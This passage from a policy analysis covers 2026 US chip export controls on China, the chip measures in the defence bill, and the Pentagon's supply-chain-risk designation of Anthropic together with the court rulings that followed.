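Morrison Foerster explain that an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if monthly reports cover the shipments, and that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt too.

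The administration made the rule in an odd way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia had reinstated him by the end of the month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

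*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, enforcement against an alleged smuggler was weak because officials wanted to preserve a trade truce, not because they deferred to industry. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

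### Chips in the defence bill

Congress, which has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, may be about to pass one on chips. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to put three export control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers whose approval the measures needed. Faisal describes them:

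- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it also covers remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching controls.

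The bill was not yet law on 5 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain over the measures because they are part of a bill he needs.

Nvidia's lobbying, with White House support, helped to remove the Gain AI Act from the 2025 defence bill. The act would have required chip makers to offer their best products to American customers before selling them to China. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were again lobbying to remove or soften the chip measures. Tiahrt (2026), a former congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that such measures would harm the American chip industry.

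After the Megaspeed scandal broke, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that can track its chips. The announcement came on 30 November, the day before Huang was due to answer questions in the House. At the Senate hearing three days later, Senator Jim Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting Banks's earlier bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" The measures had support in both parties before the scandal, so the scandal may only have made them harder to remove.

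### The platform era abroad

The US government mostly wanted internet platforms to spread abroad. In January 2010 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said in a speech that open access to the internet was an aim of American foreign policy. Two months later the Treasury loosened its sanctions so that companies could offer free chat, email and social networking to people in Iran, Sudan and Cuba. By contrast, the government wants to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

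The contrast is weaker if we look a decade earlier. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon, so Netscape had to give most foreign users a less secure version of its web browser. Software companies fought those controls for years, and the Clinton administration largely dropped them in January 2000. Platforms therefore expanded just after the industry had won its main dispute over export controls.

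Security agencies also compelled individual companies to help them during the platform era, usually in secret. When Yahoo refused to hand over users' data under a 2007 surveillance law, the government sought fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost in a closed court. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then dropped the case after finding another way in. The government restricted almost no company's products in these years, but it did not defer to companies when it wanted their data or technical help.

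### What the controls prove

Chip controls count heavily against the idea that Washington simply does what technology companies want. They are binding, carry prison terms and have cost Nvidia billions of dollars despite its repeated objections. American cloud companies lose business too, because the limit on serving Chinese customers applies to their data centres as well as to Malaysian ones. Presidents of both parties have kept the controls. The controls also govern access to computing power, which is more basic than a safety plan. Training a frontier model requires a great deal of computing power, so a government that decides who may buy or rent it has some control over who can build such models.

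A US developer can buy as many chips as it can afford and train any model on them. The chip rules don't require it to test the model, report an accident or protect the public. The closest they came to regulating models was the diffusion rule's control on model weights, which the government never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026.

American AI developers may benefit from the export controls, which keep Chinese rivals short of chips and leave more for everyone else. The Gain AI Act would have written that advantage into law, and Microsoft and Anthropic, both large buyers of computing power, supported it. If so, the controls resemble the "industrial policy" that Chander saw in Section 230, with chip makers paying part of the cost. The protection is far from complete, as the strength of China's Kimi K3 showed. It may also be a side effect, because officials worried only about China's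 military would probably have written similar rules.

Both readings are right, but about different companies. Washington has not deferred to chip makers since 2022, apart from the retreats of 2025. The controls are much weaker evidence of its attitude to frontier developers, because a government with no interest in the safety of American models could have adopted every one of them. But officials who can track a chip to a data centre in Malaysia and imprison the person who diverted it can't easily claim that AI moves too fast or is too technical for binding rules, so the lack of safety duties looks more like a choice.

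### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government has also used security powers directly against a frontier developer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it did not consider Claude reliable enough.

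On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as dangerous and the second treated it as indispensable. Biden had used the same law to get safety test results from developers.

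After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. Parloff (2026) called the designation unprecedented. Because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different decisions.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had recorded no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, by which time the ban was already in place. It kept negotiating afterwards, telling the company "we are very close here". Its lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model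 whose workings outsiders can't inspect.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September under a broader 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear losing a function it relied on. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

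The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling went against the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

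### Regulation, bargaining or punishment?

Officials regulate when they apply a known standard to every company in the same position. They bargain when they give or withhold something to get what they want from one company. They punish when they burden a company more than their stated purpose requires because of what the company has said or done.

| Federal action | Known standard for all? | What officials wanted | Closest description |
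|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences, since 2022 | Yes | Less computing power for China | Regulation |
| Revenue shares, 2025 | No | Money in return for licences | Bargaining |
| Exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems, March 2026 | Partly, since Hegseth wanted the "lawful use" term in all AI contracts | Unrestricted use of Claude | Bargaining that failed |
| Ban covering other agencies and contractors' unrelated business, February 2026 | No | A public example, according to Lin | Punishment |
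| Export restriction on Anthropic's newest models, June 2026 | No | Withdrawal of two models | Bargaining under threat |

The exclusion from Pentagon systems is the hardest to classify. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't expect "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a reasonable position for a customer, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract without calling Anthropic a security threat. The label's only added benefit to military software, compared with an ordinary cancellation, was that it kept other contractors from bringing Claude back in.

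The June restriction had a plausible safety purpose, since officials soon asked OpenAI for a similar limit. But they gave Anthropic no standard to meet, and after the events of February it is hard to rule out a wish to punish the company.

None of this resembles the platform era's hands-off policy, but the Pentagon dispute isn't safety regulation either, because the government pressed a developer to remove limits it had adopted for safety. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on vendors that limit lawful use put other suppliers under similar pressure. Some people in the industry evidently saw this pressure as a danger. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, who signed in a personal capacity, and from four technology trade groups. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February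 that none of the department's many other vendors had ever raised the same concerns.
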